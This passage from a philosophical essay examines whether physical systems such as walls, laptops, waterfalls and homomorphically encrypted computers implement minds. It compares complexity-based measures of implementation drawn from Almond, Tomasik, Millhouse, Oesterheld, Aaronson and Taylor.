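This suggests a cut-off: a mapping at least as long as the program doesn't show that the system implements it. Barta argued for this using Occam's razor. If someone needs a mapping of 10^21 + 1 bits to find a program of 10^21 bits, the simplest explanation is that they wrote the program into the mapping themselves.

Almond replied that he would want his money back, but just as much if the mapping were 10^21 − 1 bits long. A buyer would find the machine useless long before the mapping reached the length of the program. It would also be strange for a mind to be conscious if a program of 10^21 bits can find it, but not if finding it takes one more bit.

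This is a good argument against a sudden change at the cut-off, but a weaker one against treating the cut-off as the zero point of a scale. Suppose we grade a system by how many bits it saves compared with a mapping that does all the computation itself. In the example, the computer saves 9,800 bits out of 10,000 and the wall saves none. A system whose mapping takes 9,999 bits saves one. The grade then falls smoothly to zero as the mapping approaches the length of the program, and no single bit makes much difference. Barta similarly proposed that a system partly implements an algorithm to the extent that learning about the system tells you about the algorithm's results.

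Almond had considered that idea in the 1990s and dropped it. Even a brain needs some program to find the mind in it, so he worried that none of us would be "all there". A saving of 98% doesn't seem very alarming, but his question about what it is like to be partly there is still unanswered. The saving also ignores how much computation the mapping has to do. If somebody painted the program's code on the wall beside a clock, a short mapping could read the code and run it, and the wall would score almost as well as the computer.

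*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses K against Putnam, but applies it to a system's outputs instead of the mapping. If a wall's motion at one moment determines its motion at the next, someone who knows the first needs few extra bits to describe the second. Relabelling the states does not make the outputs any more independent, so the wall scores close to zero. This avoids the problem of contrived mappings, but the score measures intelligence and doesn't identify which program a system is running.

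### Tomasik's weighted sum

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, reached a view close to Almond's largely independently and turned it into a formula. Tomasik counts every interpretation of a system at once and gives the contrived ones less weight:

value of *p* = Σᵢ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c), with w proportional to 2^−K.

Here *p* is the physical system, *i* is a mapping, and *c*(*p*, *i*) is the computation the system implements under that mapping. *V* is the moral value of that computation, and *w* is the weight of the mapping. The weights for any one system add up to 1. *K* is the length of the shortest program that takes a complete bit-string description of the system and outputs the computation's state at each step.

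An ordinary computer uses the same voltage rule throughout its memory, so its mapping is short. A gerrymandered mapping specifies separately for each location whether a high voltage means 0 or 1. Tomasik objects that this hides the algorithm's complexity in the interpretation, and the formula penalises such mappings accordingly.

Tomasik thinks there is no fact beyond the physics about which computation a system really performs, so unlike Finney, he is not trying to discover one. He compares minds with tables. A sculptor could carve a table out of any large block of stone, so in a sense every block contains a table, but we only call something a table if we can naturally regard it as one. The weights in the formula represent how naturally we can regard a system as a given mind, and therefore how much we should care about it.

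Another of Tomasik's examples illustrates that naturalness is more than a matter of taste. If a model of a dog's brain indicates thirst, we can predict that the dog will soon look for its water bowl. We could use a codebook to read the same thirst into a wall, but this wouldn't help us predict where the wall's molecules will go next, because somebody has to observe their movements before extending the codebook to cover them.

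Tomasik points out that the formula strongly favours short runs and trivial computations. In the three-mapping example, mapping a single step of the mind onto the wall takes only 1,000 bits, against 10,000 for a long run. Simple automata get even more weight. Suppose an automaton moves from its first state to its second and stops. If everything before noon stands for the first state and everything after noon for the second, any object implements the automaton reliably under a very short mapping. Tomasik suggests that such computations may have so little value that their large weights don't matter, though he also considers accepting that they matter most.

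Besides considering length, Tomasik would assign a higher w to mappings under which the system is reliable and would have responded correctly to other inputs. He sketches a way to derive the weights from Bayes' theorem. But he shares Bishop's doubt that code that never runs can affect an experience, so he does not require a system to meet the counterfactual condition in full.

### Millhouse's simplicity criterion

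The philosopher Tyler Millhouse stated the idea most carefully in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), where he seeks an objective way to choose between competing computational interpretations of the same physical system. His criterion has three parts.

An interpretation is an ordered pair of functions. The first maps states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine. The second maps the machine's inputs to interventions, meaning things somebody could do to the physical system, so an interpretation covers how to operate the machine as well as how to read it. For the push-button lamp, the first function is the familiar mapping from voltages to On and Off, and the second maps Press to pushing the button and Wait to leaving it alone.

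Second, the interpretation must preserve counterfactuals. If the abstract machine would behave a certain way under different conditions, the physical system must behave in the corresponding way under the corresponding conditions. The list for the wall fails this requirement because it covers only what actually happened.

Third, among the interpretations that pass, simpler ones are better, and Millhouse measures an interpretation's simplicity by its K. He relates this to *algorithmic information distance*, which measures how far apart two strings are by the length of the programs needed to turn each into the other. He also draws on work about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". Dennett held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every bit.

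Some restriction of this kind still seems necessary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses recent work on neural networks by Sutter and colleagues that amounts to an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Chalmers's demand that states have separate parts had seemed to block such arguments, but the triviality problem returns when the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

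### A ranking or a degree?

K clearly ranks two mappings between the same system and the same machine, but it is less clear whether K also gives each system an absolute degree of implementation. Millhouse (2018), in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, confirms that his notion of implementation is graded, which he says readers easily miss. He had considered adding a threshold for readers who dislike degrees, but did not endorse one.

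Mapping length alone would be a poor grade because it would always favour Tomasik's trivial automata. Any laptop would score higher as a two-state machine than as a word processor. Millhouse avoids this by discounting the length of an interpretation by K(M), the complexity of the machine being attributed to the system, so a more complex machine can have a longer mapping without getting a lower grade. He admits that he was somewhat vague about exactly what K(M) is.

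The details of the discount matter a great deal. Suppose we want to compare three systems, each under its best mapping:

| System | K of the machine | K of the mapping | Mapping ÷ machine | Machine − mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 50 bits | 40 bits | 0.8 | 10 bits |
| Small mind | 10,000 bits | 200 bits | 0.02 | 9,800 bits |
| Large mind | 1,000,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 0.002 | 998,000 bits |

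By raw mapping length, the lamp implements its machine best and the large mind does worst. Dividing the mapping's length by the machine's length, K(M), reverses that order. Subtracting the mapping's length from K(M) also puts the large mind first, but its saving is about a hundred times the small mind's, although both save at least 98% of what they could. All three methods rank rival mappings of a single machine the same way, because K(M) is the same for every rival. So the criterion can rank mappings of the same machine, but comparing degrees of implementation across machines also requires choosing a formula, and K doesn't determine which one.

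### Millhouse's hard cases

Several ordinary features of computers seem to make their mappings complicated. David Joslin raised this problem using the example of virtual memory, a technique by which an operating system moves data between physical locations while a program is using it. A wire that stood for one bit a moment ago may now stand for something else. If the mapping has to list every move, then a laptop, like the wall, needs a long mapping.

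Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity, and that such cases may even favour simplicity criteria over the alternatives. One point in his favour is that the computer has to keep track of where it has put everything. A mapping can therefore look up the data's address in the computer's own table and read that location. The instructions for doing this stay the same length however often the data moves.

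Another case is Chalmers's input recorder, which only stores its inputs. The codebook that interprets it must specify what the machine would have done for each history of inputs, so it has to contain the machine's rules. The mapping's length is therefore about K(M), just as the clock rule is about as long as the mind's program. One might object that the recorder would run out of memory on a long enough input. Millhouse replies that the same objection would rule out any physical implementation of a Turing machine, since a Turing machine has an endless tape.

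A harder case is a program that simulates an electronic circuit by calculating the voltage at each point. Millhouse denies that simulating a machine is enough to implement it. If he is right, people who hope to upload their minds would need the simulation to meet some further condition, and he notes the irony that this resembles Searle's distinction between genuine and simulated mentality. Length alone seems unlikely to supply that condition, because a mapping that reads calculated voltages out of memory need not be much longer than one that reads real voltages off a wire.

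Joslin also imagined a "worm", a harmless virus that calculates the first thousand digits of π. It does a few steps on one computer, then moves to another, taking its digits along. Millhouse thinks the criterion would find the right computation at each stop, and that the puzzle is what makes it one continuous computation. The answer affects the grade, because a mapping for the whole journey must either list the stops, and so grow with every move, or contain instructions for recognising the worm wherever it goes.

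### Nobody can compute the grade

No program can compute K for every string, so no general method can find the shortest mapping. Finney did not think this ruled out the approach, because the shortest mapping could exist, and could determine which systems are conscious, even if nobody ever learned what it was. But he admitted he would not be completely comfortable with a theory on which a system's consciousness is an objective fact we can never know.

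The difficulty affects computers and walls differently. A better programmer could only improve the computer's grade, whereas the worry for the wall is that someone might yet find a mapping much shorter than 10,000 bits.

But such a discovery would be extremely unlikely, at least if the wall's molecules move randomly and independently of the program. Picking a wall at random and applying a random mapping to it is one way to generate runs of a program by chance. If a computer could simulate this procedure, then by a theorem about the universal distribution, the procedure cannot produce a particular run much more often than the universal distribution does, which here is about once in 2^10,000 tries. Very few walls can therefore have a short mapping. The share of walls whose mapping is *k* bits below the ceiling is at most about 2^−*k*, up to a constant factor. We can be almost certain that a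 particular wall's grade is very low, even though we can't compute it.

### Changing the language

Finney thought that K's dependence on a programming language was probably fatal to Mallah's proposal. In his earlier message he described a "measuring engine", in effect a rigged language, that represents the world so peculiarly that Einstein's mind maps very simply onto a sofa.

Changing the description language can reverse the ranking of two mappings when the gap between them is small. Suppose one mapping takes 500 bits and its rival takes 800. In a language whose lengths differ from ours by up to 400 bits, the rival could take only 400 bits while the first mapping still takes 500. Because each length can move in either direction, a ranking is safe only if the gap is more than twice the maximum difference between the languages, or 800 bits here. The gap between the computer and the wall is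 9,800 bits, so their ranking would not change.

Some real disputes involve gaps of only a few bits. Tomasik describes a machine that receives 0001 twice and outputs 0010. In ordinary binary, it has computed 1 + 1 = 2. If the digits are read from right to left, it has turned two 8s into a 4. If 0 and 1 are swapped instead, it has turned two 14s into a 13. The instruction to swap the digits is so short that describing the mappings in a different language could easily make the swapped reading the simplest.

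Observing more of a system's behaviour can help in choosing between interpretations. In another of Tomasik's examples, a learning machine repeats an action after receiving the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, then abandons it after receiving 1111, 1011 and 1000. If a leading 1 marks a negative number, as it does in many computers, the machine was rewarded and then punished, and it behaved sensibly. Someone who reads all six numbers as positive has to add an explanation of why the machine gave up an action that was bringing large rewards.

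Mallah offered two ways to choose a language without biasing the result. One was to use the simplest universal machine, for instance the one with the smallest product of internal states and tape symbols. But he conceded that simplicity can be measured in several ways, which brings back the original problem of having too many options. The other was to average K over all universal machines. There are infinitely many, so the average can depend on the order in which they are counted. Mallah wondered whether some distribution over machines might reproduce itself when the machines in it specified one another at random, which would single it out. Markus Müller later studied a closely related idea in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) and proved that no such distribution exists over the set of all computers.

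A few days after Mallah's reply, James Higgo (1999), in *RE: implementations*, proposed minimising the combined size of the machine and the program. A machine with an entire system stored in its BIOS could reproduce that system on a one-word command, but Higgo's rule would also count the size of the machine, which would be enormous. This addresses tampering with the measuring engine, as long as we can measure a machine's size. Doing so requires a language for describing machines, and someone could tamper with that language instead.

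How much the choice of language matters depends on what the grade is for. Finney wanted it to settle which minds exist, and it would be odd if that depended even slightly on a convention. Tomasik wanted to use it to decide how much to care about different systems, which he already regards as partly up to us. For him, preferring ordinary languages is one more judgement of the same kind.

### Adding up all the mappings

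Almond's argument was about the share of all programs that find a mind, but K depends only on the shortest one. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that something can also be simple by having a great many programs. It proposes counting every program and weighting each by its length, which for mappings means adding 2^−length for every program that finds the mind in the system.

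Summing the weights of all the mappings usually changes the grade little. Two mappings of 200 bits have the same total weight as one of 199, and it takes 1,024 of them to equal one of 190. To match the computer's weight, the wall would need about 2^9,800 different mappings of 10,000 bits each. The coding theorem rules out any large advantage from having many long mappings. If that many long programs produce the same output from the same wall, then some short program does too, and its weight is within a constant factor of the total, where the constant depends on the language and not on the wall.

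The sum solves neither of the formal problems. We can add the weight of each mapping we discover, but we never know how much weight is still missing. A change of language can alter the total by as large a factor as it can alter the weight of a single mapping. Summing does help with ties. According to Finney, Mallah had to add a few ad hoc rules so that each computation would have exactly one simplest mapping. With a sum, two equally short mappings can both count, so we don't have to choose between them. The sum also includes every mapping that ignores the system and generates the mind by itself, so even an empty box scores about 2^−10,000.

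## Adding fit and reading effort to the grade

A grade based only on the length of the mapping favours computations that do almost nothing, such as Tomasik's two-state automaton, which is in one state before noon and the other after. Its mapping works equally well for a brain, a laptop or a rock, because it ignores what the object is doing. If this mapping takes 50 bits, the 2^−*K* formula gives it 2^150 times the weight of the 200-bit voltage rule that maps a laptop to a mind.

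A different programming language would not remove the bias. There are infinitely many mappings and their weights add up to 1, so some finite list of them must hold 99.9% of the weight. The choice of language affects which mappings are on the list, but any such list leaves out nearly all complex machines.

Millhouse's discount for complex machines offsets the bias, but K doesn't determine which discount to use. Tomasik looked for a correction based on how well a computation fits what the system does.

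### Treating a computation as a hypothesis

Tomasik pretends that some random computation *c*, under some interpretation *i*, generated the physical history *p*. Bayes' theorem then says how plausible each pair is:

P(*c*, *i* | *p*) ∝ P(*p* | *c*, *i*) × P(*c*, *i*).

The last factor is the prior, which penalises complicated computations and mappings, perhaps by 2^−*K*. The factor before it measures fit. A program never predicts a voltage exactly. It might specify that a memory cell holds a 1, but not whether the wire is at 4.2 or 4.7 volts. So each pair needs a probability distribution over the physical states that could stand for a given computational state. The better the distribution predicts the actual voltages, the higher the fit.

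This deals with the two-state automaton, which fits the laptop very badly because its states, "before noon" and "after noon", don't indicate which wires are at a high voltage.

Unfortunately, the formula can also grade descriptions that aren't minds. The laws of physics give the best possible fit, with a mapping that leaves everything as it is. Tomasik noticed that scientists judge physical theories the same way, by a simple prior multiplied by fit. With enough data, the true physics of the system would probably get the highest grade. That is a reasonable answer to what the laptop is doing, but it doesn't tell us which mind, if any, the laptop implements.

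The collapse can happen quickly. Suppose a detailed physical model of the laptop takes 100 more bits to write than the mind's program and its mapping, so the prior favours the mind by a factor of 2^100. The physical model includes temperature and the load on each wire, which narrows the range of likely voltages by about 7% and saves 0.1 bit per reading. After 1,000 readings, the savings offset the extra 100 bits and the odds are even. After 2,000, the odds favour physics by a factor of 2^100. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so a thousand readings cover only a tiny fraction of its state at a single moment.

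The mind compares less favourably once the two-state automaton is included. In the earlier example, the mind's program takes 10,000 bits and the voltage rule 200. Under the automaton, each reading is a coin toss between high and low, so describing it takes one more bit than under the mind's program. The table adds the length of each hypothesis to the extra bits it needs, relative to the detailed physics, to describe the readings, and the lowest total is best.

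| Readings | Two-state automaton | Mind's program | Physics, if 100 bits longer | Physics, if 100,000 bits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10,200 | 10,300 | 110,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,150 | 10,300 | 10,300 | 110,200 |
| 20,000 | 22,050 | 12,200 | 10,300 | 110,200 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,200,050 | 210,200 | 10,300 | 110,200 |

If the physics is only 100 bits longer, the mind never leads. The automaton leads until about 9,300 readings, and the physics leads after that. If the physics is 100,000 bits longer, the mind leads between about 10,000 and a million readings, which at 1,000 readings per step is roughly from the eleventh step to the thousandth. The grade would then imply that a computer stops implementing a mind because it has run for too long, which would be very odd.

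One response is to count only whether each voltage is high or low, so that the detailed model has nothing extra to predict. But that choice already fixes most of the mapping, which the formula was supposed to find. Another is to build hardware whose leftover variation is pure noise, so that knowing more physics wouldn't help anyone predict it. The mind's program would then still score higher than the detailed model, but whether a mind exists shouldn't depend on unusually clean noise in the hardware.

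The physical model contains the mind's program as part of the laptop's starting voltages, but this doesn't help much. We would still have to find the mind in the physics, which was the original problem.

### Letting only goals compete

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses Bayes' theorem in a similar way, but the only hypotheses he allows are goals. Comments from Tomasik led Oesterheld to systematise the approach. Oesterheld's worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells that change their values according to a fixed rule. A structure *s* is a particular pattern of values in some finite set of cells at one moment. A goal is a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every possible history of the whole world. The degree to which *s* has the goal *u* is

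P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*).

Here P(*s* | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise *u* would have chosen to put *s* there. P(*u*) is again a prior that favours simple goals. Oesterheld illustrates the fit term with entropy. Entropy rises around nearly every structure, so an agent who wanted more of it would have no special reason to choose this one. We therefore don't say that the structure wants entropy to rise.

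The structure's welfare is the sum of *u* over all goals, weighted by these probabilities, and Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure that ever exists. The probabilities sum to 1 for each structure, so a clump of dust gets as much total weight as a person. He relies on the dust's weight going to constant utility functions, which assign the same value to every outcome and so don't affect any decision.

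The laws of physics can't be the best reading here, because they aren't a goal. Readings also don't accumulate as the system runs, because each calculation concerns a single pattern at one moment. In that sense, Oesterheld avoids Tomasik's collapse.

But a similar problem can arise among the goals. Consider the goal that exactly this pattern of cells should exist now. It fits perfectly, because an agent with that goal would choose this pattern and no other. Oesterheld expects the prior to penalise such made-to-measure goals, and it does, since writing one down requires a description of the whole pattern. But ordinary goals lose a similar amount through poorer fit. Suppose an ordinary goal takes 500 bits to write down and 2^1,000,000 different patterns would serve it equally well. The chance of picking this one is then 2^−1,000,000, which adds 1,000,000 bits to the goal's penalty, for a total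 of 1,000,500. We can write down the made-to-measure goal by stating the ordinary goal and then specifying which of the equally good patterns is meant. That takes 1,000,500 bits plus some fixed overhead, perhaps 50 bits. So the ordinary goal leads by only 50 bits, and this lead doesn't grow with the sophistication of the agent.

Even that lead disappears if the pattern has regularities unrelated to the goal, as brains and computers certainly do. If those regularities save 0.1 bit on each of a million cells, the made-to-measure goal ends up nearly 100,000 bits ahead. We could change P(*s* | *u*) so that agents prefer simple patterns, which would bring the goals back close to a tie. Oesterheld does not specify the exact form of this term, and thinks doing so would require settling what rational choice is.

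He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula. The made-to-measure goal is plausibly one such preference, since every structure satisfies it just by existing.

### Programs whose answers show up in the world

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) approaches fit by testing whether the physical world would have been different if a program had given a different answer, rather than by looking for the best description of a system. It starts from a set of joint beliefs about the outputs of programs and the state of the world, then uses a mathematical operation called the bridge transform to work out which programs the world is running.

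Suppose a program has two possible answers. It tests whether some enormous number is prime, and we have no idea what the answer is. A certain light will be green with 90% probability if the number is prime and 20% probability if it isn't. The gap is 70 percentage points, so the bridge transform assigns a probability of at least 70% to the world running the program. A wall that would look the same whatever the answer was gives no evidence that the world is running it.

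The "at least" matters because the transform never shows that the world is *not* running a program. A closer look at the wall might reveal small details that depend on the answer. Kosoy and Appel accept this because they want a finer description of the world to be able to add programs to the list of those it runs, but never to remove any. The framework also allows the world to run a program partially, for example if the world's state depends on a combination of several programs' outputs. A later version, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, also refers to the extent to which a universe instantiates a computation.

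The method only works if we are too uncertain about the answer to assign it a probability. With ordinary probabilities, the transform implies that nearly every program is always running. Trivial computations turn up everywhere here too. Kosoy's example is whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes. The verdict also depends on what somebody doesn't know, so it is hard to treat it as a fact about the wall alone.

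### Chess moves from a waterfall

None of these methods lowers a system's grade for the work needed to read a computation off it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that pointing to this work is the easiest way to refute triviality arguments. His example is a waterfall such as Niagara Falls. The laws of physics carry each starting state of the water to a different final state. Suppose we label three starting states 1, 2 and 3, and label the final states they lead to 3, 1 and 2, in that order. The waterfall then seems to compute the rule that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. With more states, we could label the starting states with chess positions and the final states with good replies, and the waterfall would seem to play chess.

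Aaronson argues that to use the waterfall to play chess, we would need an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another that turns the final state into a move. He thinks any such procedure would almost certainly work out the move by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well, uses about as much time and memory, and never consults it. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing, whoever is looking at it.

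Computer scientists have met the same difficulty. They often show that one problem is at least as hard as another by using a solution to the first to solve the second. For problems that a computer can solve fairly quickly, this proves nothing, because the translating program can solve the second problem without using the solution to the first. They therefore restrict the translating program, commonly by giving it a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A million-bit input then allows only a small multiple of 20 bits of memory. Aaronson suggests the same rule for claims about minds and waterfalls. Whatever translates between the two must be unable to do the computation alone.

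Nobody has proved the conjecture, though *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) still presents it as highly probable. The conjecture also depends on describing the states of the water in a reasonable way, since a sufficiently strange description could already contain the chess moves. Aaronson replies that every computational problem comes with such an assumption. Factoring a number, for example, is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors. That is fair, but a defender of the waterfall would dispute what counts as reasonable. Restricting the translator's computational power is a better answer, because then a strange description doesn't help unless the translator can produce it with little computation.

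More awkwardly, these theories mostly concern how the work grows as problems get larger. Ordinary chess has a fixed board, so playing it perfectly takes a fixed number of steps, which Aaronson puts at around 10^60. An afternoon of thought is also finite. In principle, somebody could store every answer in a table in advance, and a translator with that table could have very little computing power. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, call this sort of table a cheat, because the computation was done when the table was written. They compare it to a child who multiplies 771 by 81 using memorised times tables. A child who had also memorised all the three-digit products would only need to recall the answer. So effort can't replace length as a measure, because a long enough table makes any reading easy.

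The waterfall test solves the problem of trivial computations. Working out the next state of the two-state automaton takes no effort, so no object can save us effort by implementing it. But the push-button lamp also saves almost no effort, although it clearly implements its own small automaton. The test measures how useful a system is to somebody who wants an answer, and a system can really implement a computation that is so easy nobody needs help with it.

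### Charging for length and time together

The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a measure that counts both length and effort. Levin's Kt of an object *x* takes every program that outputs *x*, adds the program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time, and keeps the smallest total:

Kt(*x*) = min [length(*q*) + log₂ time(*q*)],

where *q* ranges over those programs. Doubling the running time costs the same as adding one bit to the program.

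Kt uses the logarithm of the running time so that it reflects how long a search for *x* would take. The search runs all programs side by side and gives each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. A program with 10 more bits gets about a thousandth of the time, so it finishes at the same moment as a shorter program that needs a thousand times as many steps. The search finds *x* after roughly 2^Kt steps. Applied to mappings, Kt therefore measures how hard a mind is to find for somebody who starts with no idea where to look.

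Suppose we want to know what the mind in the earlier example is doing after a million steps, each taking 1,000 operations. Asking about a single late moment matters, because recording every state takes about as much work as running the program.

| Mapping | Length (bits) | Operations | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage rule, applied to a computer | 200 | 2^10 | 210 |
| Reading the program painted on a wall and running it | 300 | 2^30 | 330 |
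| Clock rule, applied to a wall | 10,000 | 2^30 | 10,030 |
| Written list, applied to a wall | 1 billion | 2^10 | 1 billion |

The written list is quick but enormous, like the child's memorised products, so Kt penalises it. Length alone couldn't handle the painted program, and Kt does only slightly better. Carrying out all billion operations adds only 30 bits to the score, when reading the voltages already adds 10. Even an afternoon of thought that took 10^19 operations would add only about 63 bits.

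How much that matters depends on what we use the score for. If a mind's weight is 2^−Kt, each mapping's weight is divided by its running time, so those billion operations reduce the weight a billionfold. But 30 bits is negligible compared with the mind's 10,000-bit program. Anyone who agrees with Aaronson that such a wall contributes nothing will want a score that penalises running time more heavily than Kt does.

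One advantage of Kt over K is that a computer can calculate it. Once we have a mapping with a score of 330, any better one must be shorter than 330 bits and finish within 2^330 steps. A program could therefore find the best score by trying a finite number of possibilities, although this would take absurdly long.

### A mind that computes in code

Encryption separates length from reading effort more sharply than any wall does. Data under ordinary encryption has to be decrypted before anyone can calculate with it, whereas homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that is still encrypted. The Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) mentions a proposal to scan encrypted data for illegal content in this way, and warns that some claims about the technology are unrealistic.

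A simple version works for addition. To hide the numbers 5 and 8, add the secret numbers 17 and 30, which gives 22 and 38. A stranger can add these to get 60 without learning anything about the originals. You then subtract 47, the sum of your secret numbers, and get 13. *Fully* homomorphic encryption, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, handles both addition and multiplication, which is enough to run any program.

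It could therefore run a mind. In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker, in which somebody encrypts a simulation of your brain, sets it running and hides the only copy of the key. To everyone else, the computer appears to be turning one meaningless string into another.

Suppose our example mind runs under this sort of encryption, with a decryption routine of 2,000 bits and a key of 256 bits. Real keys are much longer, but software can generate them from a short random seed. A mapping can include either the key or instructions, perhaps 100 bits long, for trying every possible key until one produces something other than noise.

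| Mapping | Length (bits) | Operations | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the key | 2,456 | 2^20 | 2,476 |
| Searches for the key | 2,300 | 2^276 | 2,576 |
| Ignores the computer and runs the mind's program | 10,000 | 2^30 | 10,030 |

The search has the lower K because it is shorter to write down. K does not take running time into account, even though a computer performing 10^18 operations a second would need about 10^65 seconds to finish the search, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Under Kt, an encrypted mind's measure roughly halves with each extra bit in the key, since each extra bit must either go into the mapping or double the search's running time. This does not hold under K for long keys, because the search takes about the same number of bits to write down however long the key is.

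The encrypted computer does much better than a wall on either measure. Encryption adds a couple of thousand bits, which would hardly matter compared with the length of a real mind's program.

A commenter on a 2025 post about encrypted minds asked whether, if encryption can hide a mind, every string of bits must contain every mind, since some code would always turn one into the other. This is true of the addition example. It uses a new secret number for each value, so 22 and 38 can stand for any two numbers if the secret numbers are chosen to fit. But such a key is as long as the message, so a million states of 1,000 bits would need a billion-bit key, the same length as the written list for the wall. A 256-bit key allows only 2^256 readings of a billion-bit history, and nearly all of them are noise.

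### Moving the key and then destroying it

In the post, *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025), Jessica Taylor argues that an encrypted mind would probably still be conscious even if nobody had the key. She assumes that an ordinary digital computer can be conscious. If a company encrypted its simulated workers, ran them, and decrypted their work with a key it kept in the same room, it would get everything conscious workers would have produced, possibly including papers about consciousness. Taylor thinks the company would be getting something for nothing if no experience had taken place.

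She then moves the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year from the computer. It would be strange if one particular centimetre switched the mind off, especially since moving the key back would have to switch it on again. Finally, somebody destroys the key. If this ended the experience, an event a light-year away would have changed a mind that had no way of noticing it.

A computationalist who uses K or Kt has to decide what the mapping applies to. If it applies only to the computer, the key was never part of the system, so the mapping had to include the key or search for it from the beginning. Destroying the distant copy then changes nothing, which agrees with Taylor.

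If the mapping applies to the computer and its surroundings, it can look the key up. A few bits are enough to specify the key's location when it is in the same room. A light-year is about 10^18 centimetres, so specifying a location to the nearest centimetre at that distance takes about 60 bits for each of three coordinates, or 180 bits in total. If the key is then destroyed, the mapping has to include the key itself, which takes 256 bits. So the grade falls gradually as the key moves away, and falls a little further when the key is destroyed. Taylor finds this kind of gradual fading suspicious because it makes no difference to how the mind behaves. Almond's view allows for this, since he never expected a mind to notice a loss of measure. But he would have to accept that someone can reduce a mind's measure by destroying a written key in another solar system.

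The waterfall test gives a more troubling result, because it depends on who has the key. With the key, reading the mind takes about a million operations, while running its program from the start takes a billion, so the encrypted computer saves a lot of work. Without the key, anyone who has a copy of the program and its starting data would need far less work to run it again than to search for the key. The encrypted computer is as useless to them as Niagara Falls, although nothing inside it has changed. A defender of the test can reply that a fast mapping still *exists*, the one that includes the key, even if nobody can find it. This does distinguish the encrypted mind from the waterfall, which probably has no fast mapping. But the test then no longer measures whether anyone could use the system, which was what made it look independent of philosophical taste.

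The effort of reading a mind also depends on whether the reader is inside or outside the encryption. Another commenter pointed out that some of these schemes have a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt new data but not to decrypt anything. An observer could encrypt a copy of themselves with it and run that copy alongside the hidden mind. The copy could easily examine the mind's thoughts but could never report them to anyone outside, where reading them would still be practically impossible.

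### Must a mind be easy to work out?

Taylor concludes that if the encryption is secure, someone who knew the exact physical state of the universe, but could compute no faster than physics allows, couldn't work out what the encrypted mind was thinking. The mind knows its own thoughts, so it knows something this observer doesn't. Taylor sees three ways to explain this. Perhaps the mind's thoughts can't be worked out efficiently even from complete knowledge of reality. Perhaps whatever underlies physics can compute faster than anything inside physics. Or perhaps reality contains information that the physical state leaves out, such as facts about higher-level patterns. She thinks one of the last two is probably right, and either would make strict physicalism false.

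Several readers saw no problem with the first option. One of them, J Bostock, couldn't see why knowing the physical state of a brain should let somebody work out its contents efficiently. Another compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how a rainbow looks to an observer, even if its appearance is too hard to calculate from the individual particles, and nobody concludes that rainbows are more than physics. Taylor answered that it is unclear how hard the rainbow calculation is, whereas encryption is designed to be hard, and that any appearance that really was so hard to derive would raise the same question.

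Taylor cares about efficiency because she thinks experiences must come from some process. When someone announces the answer to a very hard calculation, we assume that a computer somewhere did the work. If getting from the physical state to the experience takes 2^256 steps, Taylor asks where those steps happen. This reasoning resembles the *speed prior*, a relative of the universal distribution that, like Kt, penalises long running times.

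But the encrypted computer has already done the mind's computation, one encrypted step at a time, without searching for any key. An outsider would need the 2^256 steps to *recognise* the computation. Only someone who thinks that experience requires a further act of decoding has to account for those steps. A later comment, apparently Taylor's, under *Celene's thoughts on consciousness* says that encrypted consciousness isn't paradoxical.

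The argument also depends on the encryption being secure, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, a famous open problem, because encryption of this kind can't be secure if the two are equal. Most current schemes rely on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, in which one must recover secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for some closely related problems. Aaronson wrote at the time that a full quantum break of learning with errors, which Chen did not claim, would also break fully homomorphic encryption. Chen's algorithm had an error that he couldn't repair, so it did not refute the assumption that learning with errors is hard.

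These assumptions are connected to K itself. Nearly all encryption needs one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Researchers had long suspected that K might be the natural problem on which all such functions depend (Quanta Magazine, 2022). In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-limited version of K is hard to compute for a typical string. A quick and accurate way to measure time-limited K would therefore make it impossible to hide a mind behind a short key.

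If someone broke the encryption, an outsider could read the mind from its physical state, and Taylor's three options would no longer be needed for that mind. But its grade would barely change. Kt would fall from 2,476 bits by a few hundred at most, because a mapping would no longer have to include the key but would still have to read the voltages and decrypt them.

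## Unreliable and partly separated machines

Bostrom's argument that implementation comes in degrees starts with a question about counting and does not involve measuring the length of any mapping. If two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, how many experiences are there? *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two, one for each brain, which feel exactly alike. *Unification* is the thesis that both brains support a single experience. The question is about experiences rather than people, since one person could perhaps have two identical experiences at once.

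### Counting identical experiences

Bostrom thinks this disagreement is about more than words, because the two theses have different consequences for ethics and for evidence.

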